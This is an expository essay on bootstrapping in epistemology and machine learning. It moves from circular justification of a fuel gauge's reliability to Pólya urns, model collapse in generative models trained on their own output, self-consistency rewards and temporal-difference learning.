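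Vogel had considered a similar complaint and answered that some good processes can produce only one result. For example, the process by which people learn that they are conscious can never show them that they are not. Titelbaum replies that everyone who starts that investigation already has justification for its conclusion, so the example does not meet his first condition.

He also proves that no-lose investigations are impossible if agents can always tell when they lack justification. Suppose the readings failed to justify Roxanne in trusting the gauge, and she could tell. She knows that a reliable gauge would have justified her, so she could infer that hers is unreliable, which the second condition rules out. The readings must therefore be certain to justify her. But if she can work that out beforehand, she is already justified, which the first condition rules out. Reliabilists cannot use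 this proof to rule out no-lose investigations, because on their view justification depends on facts the agent may be unable to detect.

Some circular tests can count against what they assume, so they are not no-lose investigations. An astronomer can use Newton's law of gravitation to calculate a planet's mass from the orbit of one moon, then use that mass and the same law to predict a second moon's orbital period. The calculation assumes the law it tests, but the observed period may still differ from the prediction. The gauge readings might also count against the gauge if Roxanne's brother left the car alone. A gauge that still read F after she had driven 300 miles would be suspect, because the distance gives her separate information about the fuel.

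### Replies in defence of circular support

Some reliabilists accept that circular reasoning can justify a belief. The philosopher William Alston held that a source's track record can justify trust in it even when the agent checks the record with the same source, provided that the source is reliable. But he admitted that this does not help anyone identify reliable sources, since a crystal-ball gazer could cite the same kind of record. On his account, Roxanne, whose gauge works, would be justified and a driver with a broken gauge would not, though both do the same thing and neither can tell whether her gauge works.

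Other reliabilists deny that bootstrapping is a reliable process. If 1,000 drivers use Roxanne's method and half have working gauges, all 1,000 conclude that their gauges are reliable and 500 are right, no better than if they had assumed it at the start. Vogel objected that the result depends on how one describes the process, since "bootstrapping with a working gauge" is always right. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty with every belief. For example, someone who recognises a maple tree through a window can be described as using keen eyesight or as using a method for classifying trees behind solid obstructions. He concedes that reliabilists who ban bootstrapping lose their answer to sceptics who doubt that people are justified in believing that their beliefs are justified. They can still answer sceptics who doubt the original beliefs.

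*Dogmatists* such as James Pryor hold that seeming to see a hand justifies believing that there is one, unless there is evidence to the contrary. This covers Roxanne's belief that the gauge reads F. It need not cover her belief about the tank, so a dogmatist can reject her reasoning at (b). The table case is harder for a dogmatist because it concerns only what Cohen sees. Pryor holds that such arguments justify their conclusions even though they cannot persuade a doubter, and Peter Markie defends bootstrapping in a similar way. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, reports Cohen's reply that bootstrapping does not persuade people when they reason alone either. The table figures support Cohen, because the table's appearance makes a trick more probable even if nobody is arguing about it. A dogmatist could still deny that such probabilities measure justification.

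Michael Bergmann accepts bootstrapping only when the agent neither doubts the source nor ought to doubt it. This condition excludes Roxanne once she asks whether her gauge is reliable, but it would let her bootstrap if the question had never occurred to her. Melchior thinks something like this happens in childhood. Children form beliefs about the world in their first year but don't acquire the concepts needed to think about their own senses until around age four. They then come to trust their senses partly on the basis of beliefs they formed through those senses.

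James Van Cleve argues that bootstrapping should be allowed because any theory strict enough to exclude it leads to scepticism, which is worse. His argument rests on a dilemma that Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, sets out for perception. It seems that nobody can trust perception without first having reason to think it reliable, or have such a reason without first trusting perception. An agent could check each source against another, but it has only so many sources and must eventually reuse one. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, adds that denying basic knowledge makes knowledge require too much reflection. A two-year-old who has never considered whether eyesight is reliable still seems to know that the dog is in the room.

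This is a good argument for trusting perception to some extent without proof, but it gives little reason to trust the gauge that way, because Roxanne can check it with a dipstick. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) gives a household example of such a check. Before a trip she weighs herself on three scales, which agree closely, and all three register the extra 3 pounds when she holds three one-pound books. After the trip all three show a gain of 4 to 5 pounds and still register the books correctly. A thorough sceptic would call this circular too, because she reads every scale with the same eyes, but the scales could have disagreed or failed to register the books.

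### Deferring to a future belief

If Roxanne plans to use a dipstick tomorrow, she can expect to know more then than she does now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle describes how an agent should treat a belief that it will hold later:

P now (H, given that P later (H) = r) = r

An agent that learns it will be 80 per cent confident of H tomorrow should therefore be 80 per cent confident now. This is sensible if tomorrow's belief will rest on everything the agent knows today plus some new evidence. The rain agent was 60 per cent confident of rain before reading the barometer, and would move to 80 per cent if the pressure fell and to 30 per cent if it did not. If a friend who had seen the barometer told the agent that it would end at 80 per cent, the agent should move to 80 per cent immediately, because it could infer from the remark that the pressure had fallen.

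Without the friend, the agent can only guess what it will later believe. Its most likely future belief is 80 per cent, since it gives a fall in pressure a probability of 0.6. If it adopted that belief now, its confidence would rise by 20 points without any new evidence. Reflection requires it to average both possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the 60 per cent it already has.

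Reflection fails when the future self will know less. Titelbaum, drawing on Frank Arntzenius, describes an agent that has evidence for a claim, knows something that undermines that evidence, and expects to forget only what undermines it. For example, the rain agent may have seen the pressure fall on a barometer it knows is broken. If it will remember the reading but forget that the barometer is broken, it can predict that tomorrow it will be 80 per cent confident, but it should stay at 60 per cent today. Reflection also fails if the agent expects to reason badly. The rain agent that updates on its own forecasts can work out that it will reach 96 per cent after three rounds, but if it adopted that belief now, it would make the same mistake in one step.

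Titelbaum states a related principle for justification, that if an agent is justified in believing that it will later be justified in believing a claim, it is justified in believing the claim now. This principle holds even if the agent expects to reason badly, because it concerns what the agent's evidence will support rather than what the agent will believe. But the principle cannot by itself rule out Roxanne's investigation. She knows only that her readings will justify her *if* the gauge is reliable, and she is trying to find out whether it is.

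### Learning by calculation

An agent can learn from its own model by working out what its beliefs imply. Chess players improve their moves by thinking, and physicists make discoveries with pencil and paper. An agent with unlimited computing power would already know everything its beliefs imply, but real agents do not. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) point out that someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage may know every relevant fact and still fail to see what follows. In their theory, people can connect only a limited number of pieces of information at once.

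A chess player considering a rook sacrifice knows the rules and can see the board. After ten minutes of calculation, the player discovers that the sacrifice forces checkmate, and is right to become more confident in the move despite having observed nothing new. The rain agent already knew what its forecast would be, so the forecast had a likelihood ratio of 1. The chess player does not know in advance whether the calculation will favour the sacrifice, so the result can be evidence about where the sacrifice leads. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends probability to this kind of uncertainty with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about the results of long computations, and refines them over time.

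The player learns what follows from the rules and the position. In chess that is enough to show that the mate is forced, because the rules are known exactly. But the player can't learn this way how the opponent will reply to a weaker move. Imagining the opponent falling into a trap a hundred times gives no evidence about whether the opponent will see it.

Scientists who use simulation rely on the same distinction. In the Monte Carlo method, a computer draws many random cases from a model to find out what the model implies. *The Bootstrap* (2024), a Carnegie Mellon University lecture, notes that the method still needs a probability distribution to draw from. Suppose a complicated weather model implies a 60 per cent chance of rain, but nobody has worked this out. Simulating a hundred days will estimate that figure with a typical error of about 5 percentage points, and simulating ten thousand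 will reduce the error to about half a point. If it actually rains on 40 per cent of such days, the model's figure is 20 points too high, and more simulation will make the forecaster more confident in it without correcting it.

In statistics, bootstrapping is a way to estimate how much a result would vary if an experiment were repeated, and it is unrelated to Roxanne's procedure. The lecture *Bootstrapping, and Other Resampling Methods* (2010) explains that researchers, who usually cannot repeat an experiment many times, can simulate repetitions from a model fitted to their data or draw new samples from the data. If Roxanne had checked her gauge with a dipstick twenty times and found eighteen matches, she could repeatedly draw twenty results at random from those twenty, putting each one back before the next draw. The match rate would typically vary by about 7 points around 90 per cent, and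 she could use that spread to judge how far to trust the figure. But the redrawn results would still average 90 per cent, and if she had made every check on level ground, she could not learn from them how the gauge behaves on a hill.

Theoretical physicists also use the word "bootstrap" for deriving results from general principles. 4 gravitons' *Why You Might Want to Bootstrap* (2020), a physicist's blog post, explains that this can shorten a calculation and suggest possibilities that nobody had considered. Bootstrapping cannot show which principles are right.

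### Where the line is hard to draw

An agent can sometimes learn that its model is false just by thinking. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, but the two together are heavier than either and should fall faster still. The theory contradicts itself, so nobody needs to drop a stone to reject it. (To show that all bodies fall at the same rate takes more than this, and in air a stone and a feather do not.)

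If finding a contradiction would lower an agent's confidence in its model, then searching and finding none must raise it. So an agent can gain some support for its model by checking it for contradictions, but only up to a limit. Suppose it gives a 10 per cent chance that the model is self-contradictory, 45 per cent that it is consistent but false, and 45 per cent that it is true. A complete check that finds no contradiction raises the probability that the model is true to 50 per cent. Repeating the check will not raise it further, because a consistent but false model passes as easily as a true one.

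A limited agent can also make mistakes when it checks its own reasoning. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied language models that attempt a problem many times and then have to recognise a correct solution. They prove that repeated attempts can make it more likely that at least one solution is correct, but cannot by themselves create a useful critic. That requires a further signal, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof by machine. A proof checker's result does not depend on what the model that wrote the proof believes, so for a question in mathematics it serves the same purpose as an outside observation. But the checker does not observe the world, so for a question about the world it can show only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

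A calculation can also reveal that an old observation supports a theory. In 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. He made no new observation, but his confidence in the theory rightly rose. The evidence came from the astronomers' measurements, and the calculation showed that the theory fitted them. If they had measured a different orbit, the same calculation would have counted against the theory.

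An agent can also learn from its own output when that output draws on memories it has not yet taken into account. People asked how many windows their home has often have to picture each room and count. They generate the picture themselves, but it draws on rooms they have seen, so they can learn something from it that they had never put into words. An experienced doctor's hunch that a patient is seriously ill may likewise draw on hundreds of earlier patients whom the doctor cannot recall one by one. If the doctor has not already taken those cases into account, the hunch deserves some weight, as a colleague's opinion would, but it should be counted only once, however often the doctor consults it.

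## Learning from samples of one's own predictions

An agent that learns from imagined days can obey conservation of expected evidence and still form unjustified beliefs. Suppose the rain agent records each imagined day in a weather diary as though it had happened, and then imagines the next. It eventually becomes certain that a particular share of days are wet, even though it has no evidence for that share.

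### The Pólya urn

Probability theorists study this loop with Pólya's urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with 6 red balls and 4 blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another ball of the same colour. Red balls stand for wet days in the diary and blue balls for dry ones, so the share of red balls is the agent's forecast and each draw is an imagined day.

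After the first draw the urn holds 11 balls. The share of red rises to 7/11 with probability 0.6 and falls to 6/11 with probability 0.4, which averages to:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same holds at every later draw, so the share is a martingale and its expected value stays at 60 per cent. The agent's arithmetic is also correct, since a Bayesian whose beliefs carry the weight of ten past days should move from 6/10 to 7/11 after seeing a wet day, but the agent makes this update without having seen one.

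In a single run, the share moves away from 60 per cent, but its movements shrink as each new ball becomes a smaller fraction of the total, and it eventually settles. Across many runs, the final shares follow a Beta(6,4) distribution, which has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. About a quarter of runs settle below 50 per cent, and about one in twelve settles above 80 per cent. The first ten draws produce half of the eventual variance.

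Meanwhile the agent's confidence grows as if the imagined days were real. After 990 of them its diary covers 1,000 days, and the agent puts the typical error of its forecast at about 1.5 percentage points. If the agent's original uncertainty was sound, the true share of wet days is a draw from Beta(6,4), and the original forecast of 60 per cent had a typical error of 15 points. The value at which the run settles is a second, independent draw from the same distribution, so it typically differs from the true share by 21 points. The loop therefore doubles the average squared error, while the error the agent reports falls to a tenth of its original value.

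Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain why the limit is random. The order of the draws doesn't affect their probability. Red then blue has probability 6/10 × 4/11, which equals the 4/10 × 6/11 for blue then red. Statisticians call such a sequence *exchangeable*. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked the share of red balls at random and then drawn every ball with that fixed probability. When the draws come from a real urn of unknown composition, the share is a fact about the urn, and the distribution describes only the agent's uncertainty about it. When the agent imagines the draws, there is no such fact behind them. The agent in effect picks at random one of the shares it had thought possible and becomes convinced that it is the true one.

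### Many runs instead of one

Statisticians sometimes run this loop on purpose. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing observations, because anyone who had seen the whole population would know the answer. Their method, *predictive resampling*, fills in the missing observations. A computer starts from the real data, draws the next observation from its forecast, updates the forecast as if that observation were real, and continues until the estimate settles. It repeats this process many times, starting from the real data each time.

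Each run gives one possible answer, and the spread of the answers measures the uncertainty. When the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model, Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem guarantees that this spread is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. For other forecasting rules, Fong and colleagues call the result a *martingale posterior*.

They demonstrate the equivalence with ten numbers from a bell curve with a true mean of 2 and a variance of 1. With a prior centred on zero, Bayes' rule estimates the mean at 1.84, with a typical error of 0.30. Each run then adds 1,000 imagined numbers, sampled from the model's own predictions. The runs settle on different estimates of the mean, and the spread of these estimates closely matches the posterior. Treating one run's imagined numbers as real data would give a typical error of about 0.03, which is ten times too small.

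The same remedy works for the urn. If an agent simulates 10,000 urns, each starting with the same 6 red and 4 blue balls, the final shares of red average 60 per cent with a standard deviation of 15 points. This matches what the agent was justified in believing at the start. The simulations add no evidence, but using all of them keeps the agent from mistaking one imagined history for the real one.

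The method is useful when a forecasting algorithm has no explicit prior or is too complicated for its posterior to be calculated directly. If the forecasts tend to shift in one direction as imagined data arrive, however, the runs may never settle, or may settle away from what the data support. Fong and colleagues therefore rely on forecasts that are martingales. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (Battiston and Cappello, 2026) shows that forecasts also settle under a weaker condition, which lets each step shift the expected forecast slightly, provided that the sizes of these shifts have a finite sum. Shifts of 1/n² at step n qualify because they add up to about 1.64, while shifts of 1/n add up to infinity. Forecasts that settle can still be wrong, and Fong and colleagues leave open how their method behaves when the forecasting model is false.

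### Sampling, sharpening and looking outside

The urn's behaviour depends on where the new balls come from. Write p for the share of red balls, N for the number of balls, and x for the new ball, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Each addition changes the share as follows:

new p = p + (x − p) / (N + 1)

This is the same update as in the moored boat example, with a gain of 1/(N + 1). If the agent samples x from its own forecast, x equals p on average, so the expected change in the share is zero, and the share settles at a random value.

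An agent may instead always enter the likelier kind of day. While p is above one half, each new ball is red and the change is certain:

change in p = (1 − p) / (N + 1)

Starting from 6 red and 4 blue, the share of red reaches 90 per cent at 40 balls and 99 per cent at 400, because no blue balls are added. Starting from 4 red and 6 blue, it goes to zero instead. This *sharpening* takes every run from the same start to the same extreme, as happened when the rain agent counted its forecast as evidence. An agent that sharpens becomes certain that every day will be wet, whereas sampling would make it certain of some share of wet days.

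Now let a fraction a of the new balls record real days, while the agent samples the rest from its forecast. If the true share of wet days is θ, then:

expected change in p = a × (θ − p) / (N + 1)

Real days move the forecast towards the truth, but each one moves it less as the urn fills. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days and one new ball in ten comes from a real day. By the time the urn holds 10,000 balls, the agent has recorded about 1,000 real days, yet its forecast has on average fallen only from 60 to 45 per cent, halfway to the truth. An agent that could pick out the real days would typically be within about 1.5 points of the truth.

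An agent can keep the pull strong by forgetting old entries, so that the gain stays at a fixed value K. Its forecast then never settles, but it varies around the truth with a variance of:

Kθ(1 − θ) / (2a + K(1 − 2a))

With a gain of 1/100 and a true share of 30 per cent, the forecast typically strays from the true share by 3 points if every entry is a real observation, by 10 points if one in ten is, and by 27 points if one in a hundred is. Without any outside observations to limit the drift, the forecast wanders until it is almost stuck at 0 or 100 per cent.

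### Model collapse

Developers can create the same loop when they train a *generative model*, a program that produces text or images, on the output of an earlier one. Shumailov and colleagues brought wide attention to the resulting decline, called *model collapse*, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), reports that the decline typically goes unnoticed at first. Early generations underrepresent rare patterns while their average performance still looks stable, and the output narrows visibly only later.

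The mathematics is simplest for a bell curve. A program draws N samples from its current curve, fits a new curve to them, discards the old samples and repeats. If it measures the variance as the average squared distance from the samples' own mean, then:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/N) × old variance

The samples' mean lies closer to the samples than the old curve's mean does, so the program slightly underestimates the spread, on average, in each generation. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent per generation and halves in about 69. The centre of the curve also takes a random step each generation, with a variance equal to the current curve's variance divided by the number of samples. By the time the spread has shrunk almost to zero, these steps have typically put the centre in error by about one original standard deviation.

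Dividing by N − 1 instead of N corrects the underestimate and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance still goes to zero with probability 1, a result that *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates from earlier work. Both can be true because random changes multiply from generation to generation. A rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the original variance, so the variance shrinks in typical runs, while a few increasingly rare runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

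Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proved that collapse can occur without a bell curve. In his model, a program repeatedly draws a fixed number of samples and builds the next distribution from them. The expected frequency of any outcome stays the same from one generation to the next, so each frequency is a martingale. Each frequency also lies between 0 and 1, and a bounded martingale must converge. But as long as two outcomes remain, the next set of samples can change their frequencies again, so the process can stop changing only when a single outcome is left. Because the frequencies are martingales, each outcome's chance of being the one that survives equals its original probability.

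Forgetting therefore makes self-generated data more dangerous for the rain agent. Suppose its memory holds ten days, 6 wet and 4 dry, and it regularly replaces all ten with imagined ones. It has a 0.6 probability of ending up certain that every day will be wet, and a 0.4 probability of ending up certain that every day will be dry. The proportion in a Pólya urn, which never discards a ball, settles somewhere between these extremes.

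The process can avoid collapse even without outside data if the number of samples grows fast enough. Ott gives this condition and an alternative, which is to keep the old data. If the first generation draws 100 samples and each later one draws twice as many as the last, the expected variance falls by only about 2 per cent in total, however long the process continues.

### Collapse in trained networks

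Population geneticists worked out the mathematics of this process long before generative models existed. In a small village, rare surnames die out because some of their bearers happen to have no children who carry them on, and the lost names do not return by themselves. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, treats each item a model can produce as a gene variant and each round of retraining as a generation. He measures diversity as the probability that two random outputs differ. If each generation learns from n outputs of the last, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time, as with the bell curve.

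Trained networks also have their own biases. Gilestro trained an image generator on thirty kinds of handwritten digits (ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses), some of which were rare. He then trained a fresh copy on the first generator's images, another on that copy's images, and so on for fifteen generations. The number of kinds an independent classifier could find fell from thirty to one. When real digits made up about 10 per cent of each generation's training data, all thirty kinds survived. He repeated the experiment four times.

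This generator collapsed faster than it would have by chance alone because it favoured its most common drawings, which sharpened the distribution it sampled from. Two networks that generated sequences did the reverse, giving some probability to items they had never seen. This slowed the collapse but let spurious items persist. Counting the surviving items therefore understated how much these networks had degraded, so Gilestro instead measured how far their probabilities had moved from the true ones.

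In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) had eight small language models write texts, mixed 2,100 of these into a pool, and trained each model on the pool, starting again from its original state. After five such generations, when all eight models contributed equally, the rate of common words such as "the" and "of" had fallen from 211 to 78 per thousand. Sentences lost their articles and pronouns, and the later parts of texts often became chains of loosely related words. However, no model began to repeat itself, and at least 94 per cent of the four-word sequences in each model's texts were distinct.

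Two runs with different random seeds drifted in almost the same direction, with an agreement of 0.993 on a scale where 1 means identical, so chance does not seem to explain this drift. If the models had settled at random, like Pólya urns, the two runs should have ended up in different places. A more likely cause is a bias common to the eight models, or to the way they generate text and learn from it. Averaging many runs would not remove such a bias, because every run contains it.

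Outside data helped somewhat. When human text made up a quarter of the pool, the models ended about 0.7 generations behind an otherwise similar run, and when it made up half, they ended about 1.7 generations behind. They still changed in much the same way. Liu and Han ran each version only once.

### How much outside data is enough

Borkar found that any fixed fraction of outside data, however small, prevents total collapse in his model. The distribution then keeps fluctuating, and its long-run average is the true distribution. He calls this *degeneration* because each generation is a noisier estimate of the true distribution than fresh observations would be. His proof does not quantify the extra noise, and it assumes that the program fits each set of samples exactly.

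Gilestro puts a figure on it for diversity. Suppose each generation learns from n outputs of the previous model and m real samples. When m is much smaller than n, diversity settles at a level close to:

true diversity × 2m / (2m + 1)

In the formula, the diversity preserved does not depend on the number of model outputs. One real sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the true diversity, and ten preserve about 95 per cent, whether they are mixed with 200 outputs or 2 million. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items over 500 generations, with 200 outputs per generation and 100 independent repetitions, and the results agreed with the exact formula to within 0.5 per cent. He concludes that the number of real samples matters, not their share. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population connected to a larger one.

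In the same model, the number of real samples determines how far an agent's beliefs wander in the long run, but their share of the outputs determines how quickly it corrects a false belief. Ten real samples among 200 outputs close about 5 per cent of the gap to the true frequencies in each generation, which halves an error in 14 generations. With ten among 20,000, halving the error takes about 1,400 generations.

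Rare items can also disappear with little change in overall diversity. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). If it makes up one sample in 10,000, then 10,000 real samples per generation give it only a 63 per cent chance of appearing. Knowing which topic the rare items belong to helps, because real data can then be concentrated on that topic. In one of Gilestro's simulations, real data about one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over ten topics preserved 7 per cent.

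Keeping several lines of models can also preserve rare items that a single line would lose. If each of five independent lines has a 30 per cent chance of retaining an item, the chance that at least one keeps it is 83 per cent. The advantage shrinks if the lines have learned from each other, because they then tend to lose the same items.

In the cases so far, each generation discards the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes a program that keeps all of it, as a developer might when collecting web text every year without knowing which of it people wrote. Each round adds a batch of real samples mixed with the program's own output, and the program fits a bell curve to the whole pool. Let r be the fraction of a round's batch that is real, and w the batch's share of the pool. The estimate converges to the truth if and only if the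 sum of r × w over all rounds is infinite.

Each product is the amount of fresh real information in that round, as a fraction of the pool. If the sum of these products is finite, some of the early error never disappears. Any fixed real fraction makes the sum infinite. With batches of equal size, w shrinks roughly as 1/t in round t, so a real fraction of 1/√t is too small, because the products then shrink as 1/t^1.5 and have a finite sum. A real fraction that shrinks as slowly as 1/log t still gives an infinite sum.

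In the failing case, where the real fraction is 1/√t, the total number of real samples still grows without limit. An agent could learn the truth from them to any accuracy if it tagged each sample with its source, but it never will if it mixes them with its own output, because that output grows faster.

Even when the estimate converges, it may do so very slowly. Turgeman and Tirer show that when less than half of each batch is self-generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, but from a higher level. Above one half, the rate declines. If 90 per cent of each batch is self-generated, halving the average squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 99 per cent it takes about 10^15 times as much, so the convergence guarantee has no practical value.

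Turgeman and Tirer also tried this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on small photographs. With some real images in every batch, the model's quality stayed above its starting level, and it improved faster with more real images. But when most images were self-generated, improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict. They suggest that the simple model and training method may be the cause.

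### Why papers disagree about collapse

In the same year as the *Nature* paper, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that models avoid collapse if each generation adds its output to the existing data instead of replacing them. Both findings hold because they concern different loops. When data accumulate, the original observations stay in the pool and each new batch has less influence than the last, as in the Pólya urn. Qiao and colleagues give the long-run result for the bell curve. With batches of 100 samples, the expected variance settles at 98.4 per cent of the true value. A program that replaced its data would lose half its variance by about the 69th generation.

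However, accumulation does not correct errors. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, without new real data, the average squared error of the mean never falls below its starting value or exceeds twice that value. In one of their settings, with 20 real samples at the start and 10 self-generated ones per round, this error rose by 74 per cent and stayed there. Liu and Han, and Qiao and colleagues, point out that researchers define collapse in several ways, and the bell curve case counts as collapse under some definitions but not others.

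| What counts as collapse | New data replace old, none real | Data accumulate, none of the new data real | Data accumulate, fixed real fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety disappears | Yes | No | No |
| Error grows without limit | Only if variance is divided by N − 1 | No | No |
| Estimate never reaches the truth | Yes | Yes | No |

The qualification in the table comes from the formula for the variance. Dividing by N shrinks the curve so steadily that its centre soon stops moving. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the expected variance constant, so the average squared error of the centre grows by the same amount in every generation. Two papers can therefore differ on whether the error has a limit because they use different divisors, which a reader could easily miss.

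Papers also disagree about mixtures of real and synthetic data. Gilestro cites work which found that larger training sets can't close the gap to real data if any lasting fraction of them is synthetic, whereas Turgeman and Tirer find that the gap closes. Much depends on whether the source of the synthetic data improves. If a fixed share of the pool comes from an unchanging faulty model, some of that model's error remains however large the pool grows. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the program that produces the synthetic data improves as its estimate does.

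Accumulating data also stops being protective if someone selects which outputs to keep. Qiao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that generates artificial patient records and keeps those most like its own patients, so that conditions rare in that hospital gradually disappear from the data. They prove that if a program repeatedly keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, its estimate moves to the target and its variance goes to zero, even when it keeps all earlier data. Simulations with 200 selected samples per round showed the same decline.

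In a simpler case, a program generates samples from a bell curve and keeps only the half closest to the mean. These samples have about 14 per cent of the original variance. If the program replaces its old data with them, the variance falls to about 14 per cent of its previous value each generation. If it adds them to the old data instead, the variance falls by about 45 per cent each time the amount of data doubles. Without selection, the accumulating program would have lost less than 2 per cent of its variance in total.

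### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority voting is also a form of selection. Developers without an answer key can ask a language model the same question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the model for giving it, so the reward depends entirely on the model's own output.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. The majority of five attempts is then right with probability:

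p³ × (10 − 15p + 6p²)

Training on the majority answer strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong. If each round makes the model answer as the majority of its samples did, the majority's probability of giving an answer becomes the model's own. A model that starts at 60 per cent moves to 68, 81, 95 and then 99.9 per cent, while one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 32, 19, 5 and then 0.1 per cent.

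Such training can still improve a model's score. Imagine 100 questions, 70 on which the model is right 60 per cent of the time and 30 on which it is right 40 per cent of the time. At first it answers 54 per cent of them correctly. After enough rounds it answers the 70 correctly every time and the 30 wrongly every time, so its score rises to 70 per cent. This gain is genuine, but it comes from information that the model already had, since a large enough vote at the start would have given the same 70 answers. The model now also agrees with itself completely on all 100 questions, so agreement no longer gives any hint as to which 30 are wrong. (In a real language model, training on one question also changes the answers to others, which could help or hurt.)

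Sunkaraneni and colleagues' result about critics applies here, since counting votes shows which answer the model favours but not whether it is right.

Gilestro simulated a population that rewards agreement. Sixty agents, each with twelve traits, evolved for 80 generations on a task in which the value of each trait depended on the others. Each agent's score combined its real performance with its agreement with the rest of the population:

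score = g × real performance + (1 − g) × agreement

The population came close to the best possible solution when real performance counted towards the score and the population also recombined its best traits and preserved variety. When g was zero, it converged confidently on a poor solution. Gilestro acknowledges that this failure follows from the design, since a rule that rewards only agreement will produce agreement. The agents were simple strings of traits, so the simulation shows how the incentive works but not how large the effect would be in a language model.

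The scoring rule suggests that an outside check needs less weight when more agents still hold the right answer. Suppose each agent holds one of two answers, and agreement means the share of agents that hold the same one. If 40 per cent hold the right answer, it earns the higher score when g exceeds one-sixth. If only 5 per cent hold it, g must exceed 47 per cent. If no agent holds it, no value of g can reward it until an agent happens to try it again.

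## Forecasts corrected toward later forecasts

An agent can learn from its own forecasts even while it is observing the world. *Temporal-difference learning* does this at every step. It is a standard method in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. The agent estimates how much reward it will collect from its present situation onwards, then takes one step. It corrects the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the situation it has reached:

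new V(here) = V(here) + K × (r + γ × V(next) − V(here))

V is the estimate, called a *value*, and r is the reward. The *discount* γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. K is the step size, which works like the gain in the boat example. The sum r + γ × V(next), called the *target*, takes the place of a measurement, although most of it may be the agent's own forecast. Researchers call using a forecast this way bootstrapping too, and it is closer to what Roxanne did with her fuel gauge than to the statistical method of that name.

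Correcting a forecast toward a later forecast usually works. Suppose a machine pays one coin a day forever and the daily discount factor is 0.9. The machine's true value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 coins. If an agent starts with an estimate of 50, its target is the day's coin plus the discounted estimate, or 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. The estimate was 40 too high and the target is 36 too high, so each correction shrinks the error and the estimate approaches 10. Discounting shrinks the error that comes from the agent's own forecast, and the real coin determines where the estimate settles. If the agent imagined two coins a day instead of counting the coins it received, its estimate would settle at 20.

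The next situation an agent encounters is also an outside observation. A driver who gets stuck in a traffic jam can sensibly raise their estimate of the journey time before getting home, because the jam gives them new information.

### Value from nothing

Now suppose an agent explores a building where there is nothing to find, so every reward is zero. It stores a single number, w, and values each room at w times the room's number. Room 1 is therefore worth w and Room 2 is worth 2w. The agent repeatedly walks from Room 1 to Room 2, but updates its estimate only for Room 1. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1:

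change in w = 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) = 0.08w

If w starts at 10, the target for Room 1 is 18, so w rises to 10.8. This also raises the estimated value of Room 2 from 20 to 21.6, so the next target is 19.44 and the gap between estimate and target grows from 8 to 8.64. The true value is zero, but the agent's estimate grows by 8 per cent with every update, passing 100 after 30 updates and a million after 150.

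An agent that starts at −10 becomes equally convinced that the rooms are terrible. Only an agent that starts at exactly zero stays there, much as the rain agent stayed at 50 per cent. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls zero a "repelling equilibrium" in an example of this kind. A smaller step size only slows the growth, but a discount below one half would stop it.

Unlike the rain agent, this agent makes a true observation at every step, since it walks into Room 2 and receives nothing. The estimate still moves because the forecast for Room 2 outweighs that observation.

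### The three ingredients

The example is part of one by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to explain why such learning can fail. The "deadly triad" is approximation, bootstrapping and learning from data that another *policy* (a way of choosing actions) produced. Removing any one of the three stops the agent's estimate from growing.

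Approximation matters because the agent uses one number for both rooms, so it cannot raise Room 1's value without raising Room 2's. If it stored the two values separately, starting at 10 and 20, Room 1's value would rise to 18 and stop. That value would still be wrong, but updates to Room 2 would eventually correct both.

Without bootstrapping, the agent would wait until it left the building and count what it had found. The target would be zero, and w would fall by 10 per cent per update. However, the agent learns nothing until it knows the outcome, which can take a long time.

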